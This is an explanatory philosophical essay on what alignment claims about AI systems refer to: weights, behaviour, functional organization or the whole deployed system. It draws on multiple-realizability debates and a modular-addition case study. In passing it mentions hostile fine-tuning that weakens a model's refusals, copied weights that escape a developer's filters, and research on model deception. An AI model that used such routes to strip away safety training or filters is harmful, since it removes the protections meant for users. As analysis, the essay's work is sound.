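# At what level of description should claims about an AI system's alignment be made?

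## What an alignment claim is about, and what a deployed AI system consists of

An alignment claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has, or lacks, goals or tendencies that its developers and users want, such as refusing harmful requests or staying honest. Every such claim is made at some level of description, meaning the terms used to describe the system, such as numbers in memory, steps of an algorithm, or observable behavior. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the claim because they have different levels in mind.

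The claim "this model refuses to help with serious crimes" can mean different things depending on who makes it, even when the model is always a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces its own. Someone who downloads the model probably means that the file of numbers they downloaded will produce refusals no matter who runs it. A tester who has sent ten thousand criminal requests and counted the replies means how the model responded to those requests, and perhaps also how it would respond to new ones. A researcher who studies the network's internals may mean that it contains a mechanism that detects harmful intent and steers the output toward refusal. A chatbot company's customer means the product, which may include a filter that deletes dangerous answers before they reach the screen. Without the filter, the product may start to help with crimes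 even though the file is unchanged.

Courts and regulators have already had to choose between such readings. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the AlienChat case in China, in which a court convicted the developers of a chatbot application of producing obscene material. The court blamed the application rather than the underlying model because it found that components around the model had elicited the behavior. Italy's data protection authority faced the converse difficulty in 2023, when it banned the ChatGPT service over the personal data in the model's training set. It let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures, although the data may have remained embedded in the model.

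### The layers of a deployed language model

The lowest level of a deployed AI system is the hardware. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and holds all three to "strict equivalence standards", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, which is 32 in the FP32 format and 16 in FP16 and BF16. BF16 uses only 7 of its bits for the digits after the leading one, compared with 10 in FP16. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the loss of precision with the number 1.00012, which both 16-bit formats round to 1.0.

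Rounding also makes the order of addition matter, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). Chips add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size, which is how many requests the machine processes together. As a result, the same model and prompt can produce different text on different machines, as Yuan and colleagues found. According to research from the company Thinking Machines, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), most of the inconsistency that users of commercial services see arises because the load on a server varies, which changes the batch size.

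The weights and the architecture are the next level above the hardware. The weights are numbers set by training, billions of them in a large model, and the architecture specifies which calculations use which weights and in what order. Together they define a mathematical function that takes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. For any sequence x₁, …, xₜ, the function gives a probability to every token that could come next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). A machine has to run the stored weights to compute these probabilities.

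When a machine runs the model, the units of the network take on temporary values, called activations, one layer after another until the network outputs the probabilities. A claim about an internal mechanism is largely a claim about activations, since they differ with every input and carry the network's response to a particular request. The software discards most activations immediately but saves some in a cache. It does this because the model produces one token at a time, each new token depends on the earlier ones, and processing those again at every step would be wasteful. Services can also keep a cache between requests and clear it after a period of inactivity, as Anthropic explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

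A sampling procedure picks each token using the network's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, which a setting called the temperature first sharpens or flattens. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for token i, its probability at temperature T is exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), so a low T favors the highest-scoring tokens. Suppose that after some criminal request a network at temperature 1 gives 99 percent to a token that begins a refusal and 1 percent to a token that begins a helpful answer. Greedy decoding will start the refusal every time, while random sampling at that temperature will start the helpful answer about once in a hundred attempts. Whether the model refuses therefore depends partly on sampling settings, which are not part of its weights.

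A build is one exact version of a model as it runs, including its weights, numerical format and inference software. A product name does not identify a specific build. Cloud providers may update a model's weights without changing its name or announcing the update, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). OpenAI includes a "fingerprint" field in its replies to help customers track such changes.

The remaining layers are text and ordinary software. The system prompt is the instructions that a product's operator places before the user's words. The network processes it as more tokens. It often sets up a persona, which is the character a language model presents in a conversation, with its own style and apparent values. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies prompts and tools, divides tasks and passes on outputs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the scaffold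 also sets how much reasoning to request and how much earlier reasoning to send back at each turn. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes in these outer layers caused six weeks of complaints about quality in 2026, while the weights stayed the same.

Lawyers and standards bodies mainly divide this stack into model and system, but they have not defined the boundary precisely. Sun and colleagues gathered 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and found that many left the boundary ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the weights) and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, too, a model becomes a system only when components such as a user interface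 are added. The European Commission concludes from this that an AI agent will typically count as a system, since it usually has some form of interface.

### Supervenience and disposition

Two terms from philosophy help explain how these layers bear on an alignment claim. Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones when there can be no higher-level difference without a lower-level difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco painting down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same colors and shapes as the original, so these supervene on the molecular facts. But it could sell for a different price, because the price depends on who painted it.

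Two AI products with identical weights can behave differently because their sampling settings or system prompts differ, so behavior does not supervene on the weights alone. If two systems also have the same build, prompts, scaffold, random numbers and order of arithmetic operations on the chips, the same inputs must give the same outputs. The dependence runs only one way, since systems with different weights may still behave alike. That would be a case of multiple realization, in which lower-level structures that differ in relevant ways give rise to the same higher-level property.

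Supervenience does not determine which description to prefer. Philosophers agree that reducing one set of properties to another requires supervenience, but whether supervenience is enough depends on how they define reduction. Someone can accept that every fact about refusals depends on numbers in memory and still deny that a list of those numbers is a useful account of refusing.

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A glass is fragile even if nobody strikes it. "This model refuses to help with serious crimes" normally ascribes a disposition, since it covers requests that nobody has made. The simplest analysis is that a thing has a disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the standard counterexamples,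 and they carry over to AI products rather well:

- A fragile glass inside packing material would not break if struck. The packing masks its fragility, much as an output filter masks a model's tendency to give dangerous answers.
- A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck near a person who hates the sound of styrofoam and tears up any dish that makes it. The dish mimics fragility. A filter that puts a stock apology in place of the model's answer produces a similar imitation of a model that refuses.
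- A dead electrical wire may be attached to a device that makes it live at the moment of contact. It would conduct if touched, yet it is dead until then. A service that passes suspicious requests to a second, more cautious model works on the same pattern.

Some philosophers reply that the packed glass lacks the disposition to break when struck, and has only the disposition to break when struck without packing. Applied to AI, this means that a claim about a model's behavior should state its conditions, for example that the model refuses when it runs without a filter, at temperature 1, with no system prompt. That requirement seems sensible, and many published claims would not meet it.

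Philosophers also disagree about whether an object's dispositions always depend on the object alone. A key loses its disposition to open a certain front door when the owner changes the lock, though the key itself hasn't changed. One reply is that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps. If some dispositions do depend on surroundings, a model could gain or lose a tendency when its scaffold changes, even if its weights stay the same.

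### Which thing, and in which vocabulary

The word "level" tends to conflate the question of which thing has a property with the question of which vocabulary to use in describing that property. The two are easy to tell apart for a glass. The glass is the fragile thing, and we can describe its fragility as such or in terms of the weak bonds between its molecules. They are easier to confuse for an AI system, because a single file of weights can be described as a list of numbers, as an algorithm, or by the outputs it would give when run, and the vocabulary of behavior applies equally well to a build, a conversation or a whole product.

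In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers considers candidates for what a user is talking to, including the abstract model and the particular hardware that runs it. He argues that the user is instead talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, with something like beliefs and desires. If he is right, a tester who finds honesty in one conversation has learned about that entity, and needs a further argument to draw conclusions about the model behind it.

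David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed the best-known scheme for addressing the question of vocabulary. His computational level covers what task a device performs and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers how a physical system carries them out. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Its task is addition, so the order of the groceries cannot affect the total. Its algorithm might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, and either cogs or transistors could perform these steps.

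Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to AI. They begin with the training task, predicting the next token, and reason that a model should do worse when the right answer is improbable text. GPT-4's results fit this prediction. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. For the algorithmic level, they borrow methods from psychology. GPT-4 answered cautiously when asked directly whether women are poor at management, but in a word-association test it often linked "Julia" with home and wedding and "Ben" with management and salary. For the implementation level, researchers can replace the activations at one place in the network and see how the output changes.

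The scheme fits language models imperfectly. Ku and colleagues put weights and units at the level of implementation, but different chips can run the same weights, so there is a further level of implementation beneath them. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had listed four levels, with "particular mechanisms" between the algorithm and the hardware, and weights fit better there. The border between algorithm and implementation is also blurred in neural networks, as Ku and colleagues concede. Training produces a language model's algorithm and weights together, rather than starting with a written algorithm and finding weights to carry it out.

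Marr's task level is also hard to apply. Predicting the next token is a clear objective, but later stages of training reward other things, and debates about alignment are often about what the ideal assistant would do. Marr's levels also describe a single device in several ways, so they cannot settle whether that device is the network or the network plus its scaffold.

### Four changes that can serve as tests

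Engineers often change one part of an AI system while trying to keep the rest. Quantization stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A 4-bit format can represent at most 16 values. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or scores of another, the teacher. The student may be much smaller and need not share the teacher's architecture. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. The EU AI Act refers to models "fine-tuned into new models", which raises the question of whether a claim about the old model still holds. Scaffolding means building or changing the software around a model.

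| Change | What engineers aim to keep | What they alter |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Architecture and behavior | Number format, and with it the exact values of weights or activations |
| Distillation | The teacher's behavior on the chosen tasks | The weights, usually the size, often the architecture |
| Fine-tuning | Architecture, and most behavior outside the new data's subject | Some or all of the weights, and the behavior that the new data target |
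| Scaffolding | Weights and architecture | Prompts, tools, division of tasks, and which earlier text reaches the model |

This means the changes can be used as tests. If refusals survive a change that replaces every weight, they did not depend on those particular weights, at least for the requests tested. If refusals disappear after a change of scaffold, the weights alone were not enough to produce them. The middle column lists only intentions, though, and we need measurements to tell whether a given change matched them. Fine-tuning is the least clear test of the four because it alters the weights and some of the behavior at the same time.

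There are four proposed answers to the question of what alignment claims should be about. The first is the weights, the numbers that every copy of a model shares. The second is behavior, including what a system would do on inputs it has not yet received. The third is functional organization, the pattern of causal roles that a system's internal states play, whatever those states are made of. The fourth is the whole deployed system, including its scaffold. Weights and deployed systems are things that could be aligned, while behavior and functional organization are ways of describing alignment, so a person could consistently accept one answer of each kind.

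## Multiple realizability and the tests for it

If two models built in different ways can share a tendency to refuse criminal requests, a claim about that tendency need not mention those differences. Philosophers call a property multiply realizable if different structures can produce it, and they call each of those structures a realizer. They have argued since the 1960s about whether mental states are multiply realizable. The argument began with pain, but most of it is about how to tell whether two things are the same at one level and different at another, which is also the difficulty with AI models.

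### Putnam on pain

In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers held that every type of mental state is a type of brain state. In *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967 under another title), Putnam treats this as a scientific hypothesis that is probably wrong but not absurd. People can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, yet its temperature is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Pain might turn out to be a brain state in the same way.

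Putnam objects that the theory requires too much. It needs one physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain and could not occur in a creature incapable of pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be able to have this state, as must any extraterrestrials that can feel pain. He admits that evolution might have reached the same state many times, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and are physically very similar. But the theory covers all psychological states. If even one state, such as hunger, had different physical bases in mammals and octopuses, the theory would fail, and he thinks it "overwhelmingly probable" that there is such a state.

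Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* puts the argument in a short form:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. David Lewis rejected the second premise in 1969 with a comparison to a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem to conflict until someone adds "this week" and "last week". In the same way, pain could be one brain state in humans and another in octopuses. A critic could instead define a single state as "the human state or the octopus state". Putnam dismisses that as ad hoc without saying what is wrong with it, and much of the later debate is about whether that dismissal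 was justified.

The first premise is about what *can* realize a mental kind. Imaginary Martians may be enough to refute a strict identity, but a scientist can't learn from them which realizers exist. Someone who has compressed a language model and wants to know whether it still refuses needs an actual case of multiple realization.

In place of the brain-state theory, Putnam proposes that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He describes an organism by a table that gives, for each internal state and set of sensory inputs, the probabilities of the next state and of the organism's movements. For example, an organism in state 3 whose skin sensors detect a burn might have a 90 percent chance of entering state 7 and an 80 percent chance of crying out. The table defines state 3 only by its place in this pattern, so it doesn't specify the state's physical makeup. To feel pain, an organism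 would need a table that includes something like preferences, an ability to learn and sensors for bodily damage. Putnam concedes that every system fits some such table, and later critics developed this point into the objection that any system can be read as running any program.

He also argues that similar behavior in two systems gives us at least some reason to suspect similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. If he is right, a tester who sees two models refuse the same requests has some evidence that their processing is organized similarly, but very little evidence that their weights are similar.

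### Fodor on why there are special sciences

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from psychology to every science other than basic physics. He accepts that every event is physical but denies that every useful category in economics or psychology corresponds to a useful category in physics. He thinks philosophers had confused these two ideas.

Suppose a special science has a law that S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations, written S₁x → S₂x. A classical reduction of this law to physics requires a physical law, P₁x → P₂x, and two "bridge laws" that connect the vocabularies, S₁x ↔ P₁x and S₂x ↔ P₂x. Fodor adds that P₁ and P₂ must be natural kinds, by which he means roughly the categories that appear in a science's laws. Many true descriptions fail this condition. For example, "traveled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower" is true of many objects, but it isn't a natural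 kind because no science has a law about such objects.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic generalization that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which people make with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing checks. These exchanges are alike in their economic role. Each also has some physical description, but a description that covered all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of alternatives joined by "or", and it would be astonishing if physics had a law about the things on that list.

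We should therefore expect at most a statement of the form Sx ↔ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx, where ∨ means "or". Each physical state on the list leads by its own physical law to some state that counts as S₂. In Fodor's view, joining these laws with "or" does not produce another law. Sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis and friction causes heat, but nobody would call it a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat.

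This account also explains why laws in the special sciences have exceptions. If a state on the list for S₁ has no physical law connecting it to any state on the list for S₂, the higher-level law fails in that case, though no law of physics does. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would then have no generalizations about money. A similar trade-off arises with the claim that "models that have had safety training refuse dangerous requests". The claim may be worth keeping even if it fails for one numerical format, and the arithmetic would explain the failure.

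### Kim's jade

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) accepts that mental states have many realizers and argues that this is a problem for psychology. He compares them to jade, which is two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite, though people once thought it was one. Suppose millions of samples had confirmed that jade is green, but we then found that every sample was jadeite. "Jade is green" would combine a well-supported law about jadeite with an untested one about nephrite.

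Philosophers call a category projectible if observing some of its members supports predictions about the rest. Kim shows why lists of unlike things are not projectible. Suppose observations of many Fs support "all Fs are G". The same Fs are also instances of "everything that is F or H is G", whatever H may be. If they supported that claim too, they would support "all Hs are G", and we could learn about Hs without observing any.

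Kim argues that pain, like jade, is not a single scientific kind. Experiments might show that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, but this result would depend on how human brains are wired, so we would have no reason to expect it of Martians with different wiring. He supports his argument with the principle that an instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of whatever realizes it on that occasion. If science groups things by their causal powers, and the realizers of pain have different powers, then pains do not form a single kind. Psychology would break up into a separate theory for each physical structure, as the theory of jade is just the theory of jadeite plus the theory of nephrite. Human psychology is still possible because human brains happen to be fairly alike.

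This argument bears on alignment research more directly than anything in Putnam or Fodor. If a researcher has studied deception only in models with one architecture and one style of training, the findings may not apply to deception in other models, just as findings from samples of jadeite may not apply to nephrite, the other mineral called jade.

One reply is that some properties, such as temperature, support prediction even though their realizers vary widely. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is something different in a solid or a plasma, and that even a vacuum containing no molecules can have a temperature. Heat still flows from the hotter body to the colder whatever they are made of. Brittleness seems not to support prediction across materials in this way. Colin Klein found that discoveries about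 brittle steel rarely carry over to brittle glass.

Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, gives the biological example of lateral inhibition, in which a strongly stimulated receptor in the eye dampens the signals of its neighbors. This happens in both horseshoe crabs and mammals, although their eyes are built differently. Horseshoe crabs have compound eyes with about a thousand cones each, and the nerve fibers connecting neighboring units look like a random tangle. Mammalian retinas have neat layers and many more types of cell. The two also use different chemical messengers, histamine in the crab and GABA in mammals. Lateral inhibition sharpens edges, and on the standard theory it also produces Mach bands, an illusion in which light or dark stripes appear at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. Crabs, cats and primates are all subject to this illusion. Engineers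 have also built lateral inhibition into silicon chips, whose electrical responses resemble those of living retinas.

So different mechanisms can support the same predictions. Weiskopf warns that lateral inhibition may not fully explain Mach bands, but the crab and the mammal do share it. He concludes that we have to find out case by case whether a functional category is a scientific kind. That seems right, and it leaves much of Kim's worry unanswered. The crab example is persuasive because biologists examined both kinds of eye instead of studying one and assuming the other would match.

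### Comparing minds coarsely and brains finely

Other critics deny that the realizers are as different as philosophers have assumed. Bechtel and Mundale (1997) point out in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* that neuroscientists have always treated brain areas as common to many species. Korbinian Brodmann, whose map of 47 areas of the human cortex is still used, drew on 55 species and gave corresponding areas the same numbers. Researchers study the macaque's visual system to understand the human one. Brain-imaging studies average results across many people, which would obscure most patterns if human brains differed as much as the argument suggests.

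Bechtel and Mundale think multiple realization looked obvious because philosophers used a coarser standard to compare mental states than to compare brains. They counted hunger in a human and an octopus as the same state because both look for food, ignoring what each one eats and how it searches. But they counted the two brains as different because of fine anatomical detail. If the coarse standard is used for both, the same mental state goes with the same brain activity, and if the fine standard is used for both, the mental states differ as well. Whether two things are the same also depends on the purpose of the comparison, which philosophers had usually left out.

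McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that the success of brain mapping does not count against multiple realization. They say that Bechtel and Mundale share with their opponents the mistaken assumption that if a mental state has many realizers, studying any one of them can't help us understand it. Chess has many realizers, including carved pieces, coconuts on a beach and computer programs. Someone who did not know the rules could still learn something about them from a particular set, because eight pieces of the same size and shape probably all move the same way. So a person who thinks honesty has many realizers can't use that as a reason to ignore the inside of a network.

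The reply deals with the evidence from brain mapping but not the complaint about mismatched standards, which applies with some force to AI. If we call two models honest because both score above 90 percent on a test, but call their weights different because one number out of billions differs in its last digit, multiple realization is guaranteed and uninteresting. Weiskopf's crab is a better case because lateral inhibition is specific enough to predict an illusion, and neurobiologists would recognize the differences between the two retinas for their own purposes.

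### Corkscrews, and four conditions

Lawrence Shapiro raised a related objection in 2000, using corkscrews. Two corkscrews that differ only in color are not two realizations of a corkscrew, because color has nothing to do with removing corks. A steel corkscrew and an aluminum one are not two realizations either, so long as both metals are rigid enough, because the same properties enable both to remove corks.

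Shapiro built a dilemma on this. If two supposed realizers share the properties that let them do their job, they are not different realizations. If they do the job by different means, they may have so little in common that grouping them is pointless. He calls the laws that would cover such a group "numbingly dull" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), for instance that all mousetraps can catch mice.

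The crab and mammal eyes are one answer, since the generalizations they share are not dull. Kenneth Aizawa gave a second, pointing to cases where one difference compensates for another. The resistance of a wire is ρL/A, where ρ depends on the material, L is the length and A is the cross-sectional area. Doubling both the length and the area leaves the resistance unchanged, although either change alone would affect it. Differences can also compensate for each other in neural networks, many of which contain units that output the larger of zero and their input. If we double all the weights leading into such a unit (together with any constant added to its input) and halve all the weights leading out, the network computes the same function with different weights.

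Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned these objections into a set of conditions, which they defended at length in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two things A and B are a case of genuine multiple realization only if:

1. One science or model classifies A and B as the same kind.
2. Another science or model classifies them as different kinds.
3. The features that lead the second science to separate A and B are among those that lead the first to group them together.
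4. The differences that the second science finds between A and B do not just correspond to differences that the first science already recognizes among members of the kind.

Corkscrews of different colors fail the third condition. An experiment on ferrets illustrates the fourth. Researchers rerouted the nerves of ferret embryos so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The case resembles multiple realization because the animals could still see, but it fails the fourth condition because they saw worse than normal ferrets, so the difference in their brains went with a difference in their vision. Shapiro and Polger want cases that are "differently the same", and they think such cases are fairly rare.

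These strict conditions are useful for alignment claims, although a defender of multiple realization could fairly ask why small differences in performance should matter so much. If a compressed model refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests and the original refused 99 percent, it would be misleading to call them two realizations of the same safe disposition.

Rosa Cao, a philosopher of neuroscience, reaches a similar conclusion by examining function. The usual examples of multiple realization are objects with one clear purpose, such as mousetraps. Neurons, by contrast, do much more than send all-or-nothing electrical signals, and because of how the brain evolved, its handling of energy is bound up with its handling of information. An artificial part that copied only the electrical signals would leave out some of what a neuron does. Cao concludes that such a complicated role allows far fewer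 realizers than functionalists assumed.

Cao's point about entangled metabolism applies less directly to computer chips, since engineers try to keep the power supply from affecting the arithmetic. But more demanding roles still have fewer possible realizers. Many systems, including a program that always refuses, could fill the role "replies to this list of fifty requests with a refusal", while far fewer could fill the role "weighs possible harms sensibly in any conversation".

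### Conditional irrelevance

Much of this dispute is about which categories should be called kinds. James Woodward, a philosopher who works on causal explanation, offers a test that avoids this question. The test is whether lower-level details still make a difference to an effect once we hold a higher-level variable fixed.

Let E be the effect we want to explain, X the higher-level variable and Y the lower-level details. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if three things are true:

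- Some changes to X change E.
- Some changes to Y change E.
- Once X has a given value, no further change to Y that is compatible with that value makes a difference to E.

When Y determines X, the last requirement is that for any two settings y and y′ of the details, if X(y) = X(y′), then P(E | do(y)) = P(E | do(y′)). Here, do(y) means that someone sets the details to y, as in an experiment, rather than just observing them at y.

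A bag of coins on a kitchen scale is a simple case. E is the reading on the scale, X is the total weight of the coins, and Y is the weight of each coin. The individual weights affect the reading only through their total. Swapping a light coin for a heavy one changes the reading, but replacing a 4-gram coin and a 6-gram coin with two 5-gram coins does not. A person who knows the total can predict the reading, and also knowing the weight of each coin would not improve the prediction.

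The result depends on the effect. If E is what the coins will buy, the total weight is no longer enough, because two bags of equal weight can hold different sums of money. Jade gives mixed results too. Even among stones we know are jade, hardness depends on the mineral, since jadeite is somewhat harder than nephrite.

Engineers can run this test. Suppose X is a model's refusal rate on a standard set of requests, Y is the number of bits per weight, and E is its refusal rate on requests of a new kind. If even one pair of builds with different number formats scores the same on the standard set but differs on the new requests, the format is not conditionally irrelevant. Showing that the format *is* irrelevant takes much more evidence, because no one can try every setting of billions of weights, and the strength of the result depends on how varied the tested changes are. In practice, irrelevance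 will usually be approximate, so a report should include the size of any remaining difference.

The test is trivial if X already contains E. For example, if X is everything a model would ever do and E is its refusal tomorrow, the weights are irrelevant given X only because of how we defined X. X is useful only if we can establish it without first observing E.

### Two networks that add

The clearest case of different algorithms producing the same answers comes from very small networks. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 59, which works like addition on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 58. For example, 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 is 11 past a full turn. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and both networks described here answer all of them correctly.

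Each network places the numbers around a circle, mapping the number a to the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The networks differ in what they do next.

The researchers named the first method the Clock. It adds the angles of the two inputs using the school formulas cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb. These require multiplying a value from one input by a value from the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the part of the network that decides how much each token draws on the others. The network then gives every possible answer c the score

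cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The other method, the Pizza, appeared in networks whose attention the researchers had fixed, so that they could average the two inputs but not multiply them. The average is the point halfway between a and b, somewhere inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, and these lines cut the disk into slices. To score an answer c, the network can measure how far the midpoint extends along c's line and subtract how far it lies to the side, ignoring the signs of both distances. That takes only absolute values, which simple units can compute. The score comes out close to

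|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are and is the same for every c, so it changes the highest-scoring answer's lead over the others but not which answer scores highest. When a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the center, where the slices are narrow. The following table gives the scores for k = 1.

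| Inputs | Answer from both networks | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 30 | 40 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 5 and 35 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

The trained networks add up the scores from several values of k, which helps the Pizza with pairs that a single k handles badly. Its scores still depend on the distance between the inputs, and the researchers used this dependence, along with measurements inside the networks, to tell the two methods apart.

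The Clock and the Pizza meet all four of Polger and Shapiro's conditions for multiple realization if we compare only their final answers. Both are perfect adders, they use different algorithms (so they differ at Marr's algorithmic level), the algorithms differ in the steps that produce the sum, and this difference doesn't go with any difference in their answers. If we compare their full scores, they fail the last condition because the difference in method goes with a difference in output, as it did with the ferrets.

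Conditional irrelevance gives the same split result. Given that a network adds correctly, the method makes no difference to the answer it ranks highest. But suppose someone adds random noise of up to 0.001 to each score in the one-frequency version. For 5 and 35, the Clock's lead over the next-best answer is about 0.006, so its highest-ranked answer will still be 40. The Pizza's lead is far smaller, so the noise can change its answer. The choice of algorithm would also affect the answers users see under random sampling, since the chance of drawing each answer depends on the gaps between scores.

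### Same behavior, relative to what?

A formalism from 2026 helps to state what is going on here. It describes the setting in which a computation runs, called a substrate, by four components:

- **A language L**, the set of expressions that the substrate accepts, such as valid Python programs or sequences of tokens.
- **A meaning map ⟦·⟧**, which assigns to each expression a behavior in some fixed space of behaviors B.
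- **A resource profile R**, covering limits such as time, memory and numerical precision.
- **An observable interface O**, which determines what an observer can see of the behavior.

For example, Alice can send Bob €500 through a website, by telephone or by check. The languages (form fields, spoken words, ink) and costs differ, but the meaning is the same: €500 moves from her balance to his. A fraud detector that monitors only the website has a narrow interface, so it will miss the same fraud over the telephone.

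Two substrates have the same behavior if their meaning maps lead to the same element of B, so whether their behavior counts as the same depends on what B contains. The two adding networks, the Clock and the Pizza, correspond to a single element if B is the set of functions from pairs of numbers to final answers, but to two elements if B is the set of functions from pairs of numbers to complete lists of scores. The formalism includes a similarity measure that runs from 0, for substrates with no behavior in common, to 1, for substrates with exactly the same behaviors. The same two networks score 1 with the first choice of B and 0 with the second.

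The interface raises a separate problem. Even after we have settled on full scores as the behavior that matters, a tester who sees only final answers will find no difference between the networks. The tester would be wrong to report that they behave alike, because the interface hides a difference in B. The tester could ask all 3,481 test questions and still miss it.

The formalism does not determine which B to choose, and no calculation could. For a pocket calculator, final answers are probably enough. For a language model that uses random sampling, the probabilities of its answers matter as well. If developers are going to compress the model or train it further, they also need to know how close it came to giving a dangerous reply, since two models with identical answers on every test may differ in this.

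## The case that alignment belongs to the weights

A tester who worries that two models differ despite giving identical answers would naturally look for the difference in their weights. The simplest of the four views places alignment there too, so that calling a model honest is a claim about one particular set of numbers. Hardly anyone states the view so bluntly, but people act on it when they download a model because its developer reported that it was safe.

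### The argument

An AI system's weights persist from one conversation to the next, while its activations and caches are temporary. If a model with no system prompt refuses to explain credit-card fraud on Monday and again on Tuesday, in conversations with no text in common, something that persisted must explain both refusals. The weights are a better candidate than the architecture, because models with the same architecture often differ in what they refuse.

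Weights are also easy to identify. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of weights into a short code that will almost certainly change if even one digit of one weight changes. Two people can compare codes to confirm that they are discussing the same weights, which they can't do with a persona or a disposition.

The next step is about how much the weights determine. Write W for the weights, A for the architecture, and x for the text so far. Let R be the runtime, meaning the hardware and software that run the model, including the numerical format and the order in which the chips add numbers. Then

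P(next token | x) = F(W, A, R, x).

Suppose two models share A and R but give different probabilities to some token after the same text x. Everything on the right-hand side is the same except W, so their weights must differ. Once we fix the architecture and the runtime, a model's probabilities therefore supervene on its weights. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (at temperature 1), so the weights fix that as well. They determine the value of F for every possible input, including requests that nobody has made, whereas a test with ten thousand requests samples F at only ten thousand points.

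The weights also carry information that present behavior does not reveal. A model that refuses all questions about nerve agents may still have the chemistry stored in its weights, and further training can sometimes bring back knowledge that developers thought they had removed. Even two models that compute exactly the same function can react differently to the same training. For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit turns an input x into the output v · max(0, ux). One copy has u = 1 and v = 1, and another has u = 2 and v = ½. The doubling and halving cancel out, so both copies give the same output for every input, but the same training can change those outputs by different amounts.

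Now train each copy on one example, in which the input is 1 and the correct output is 0. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. If we measure the error as half the square of the output, the adjustment to u is proportional to the output times v, and the adjustment to v is proportional to the output times u. With a step size of 0.1:

- The first copy moves to u = 0.9 and v = 0.9, and its output for the input 1 falls from 1 to 0.81.
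- The second copy moves to u = 1.95 and v = 0.3, and its output falls from 1 to 0.585.

If the output measured how strongly a model refuses, one step of hostile training would have weakened the second copy's refusals more than twice as much as the first's. In the terms of the conditional irrelevance test, the weights still affect what training does when we hold the model's entire present behavior fixed. This matters to any developer who plans to publish a model that strangers can fine-tune, and I know of no better reason to look past behavior to the weights.

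The last step of the argument is that developers release, secure and test weights. A company that publishes a model publishes its weights, and a thief who copies the file gets the model without the company's filters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its GPT-6 Astra model lists encrypting checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) among the precautions for a model with dangerous hacking abilities. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

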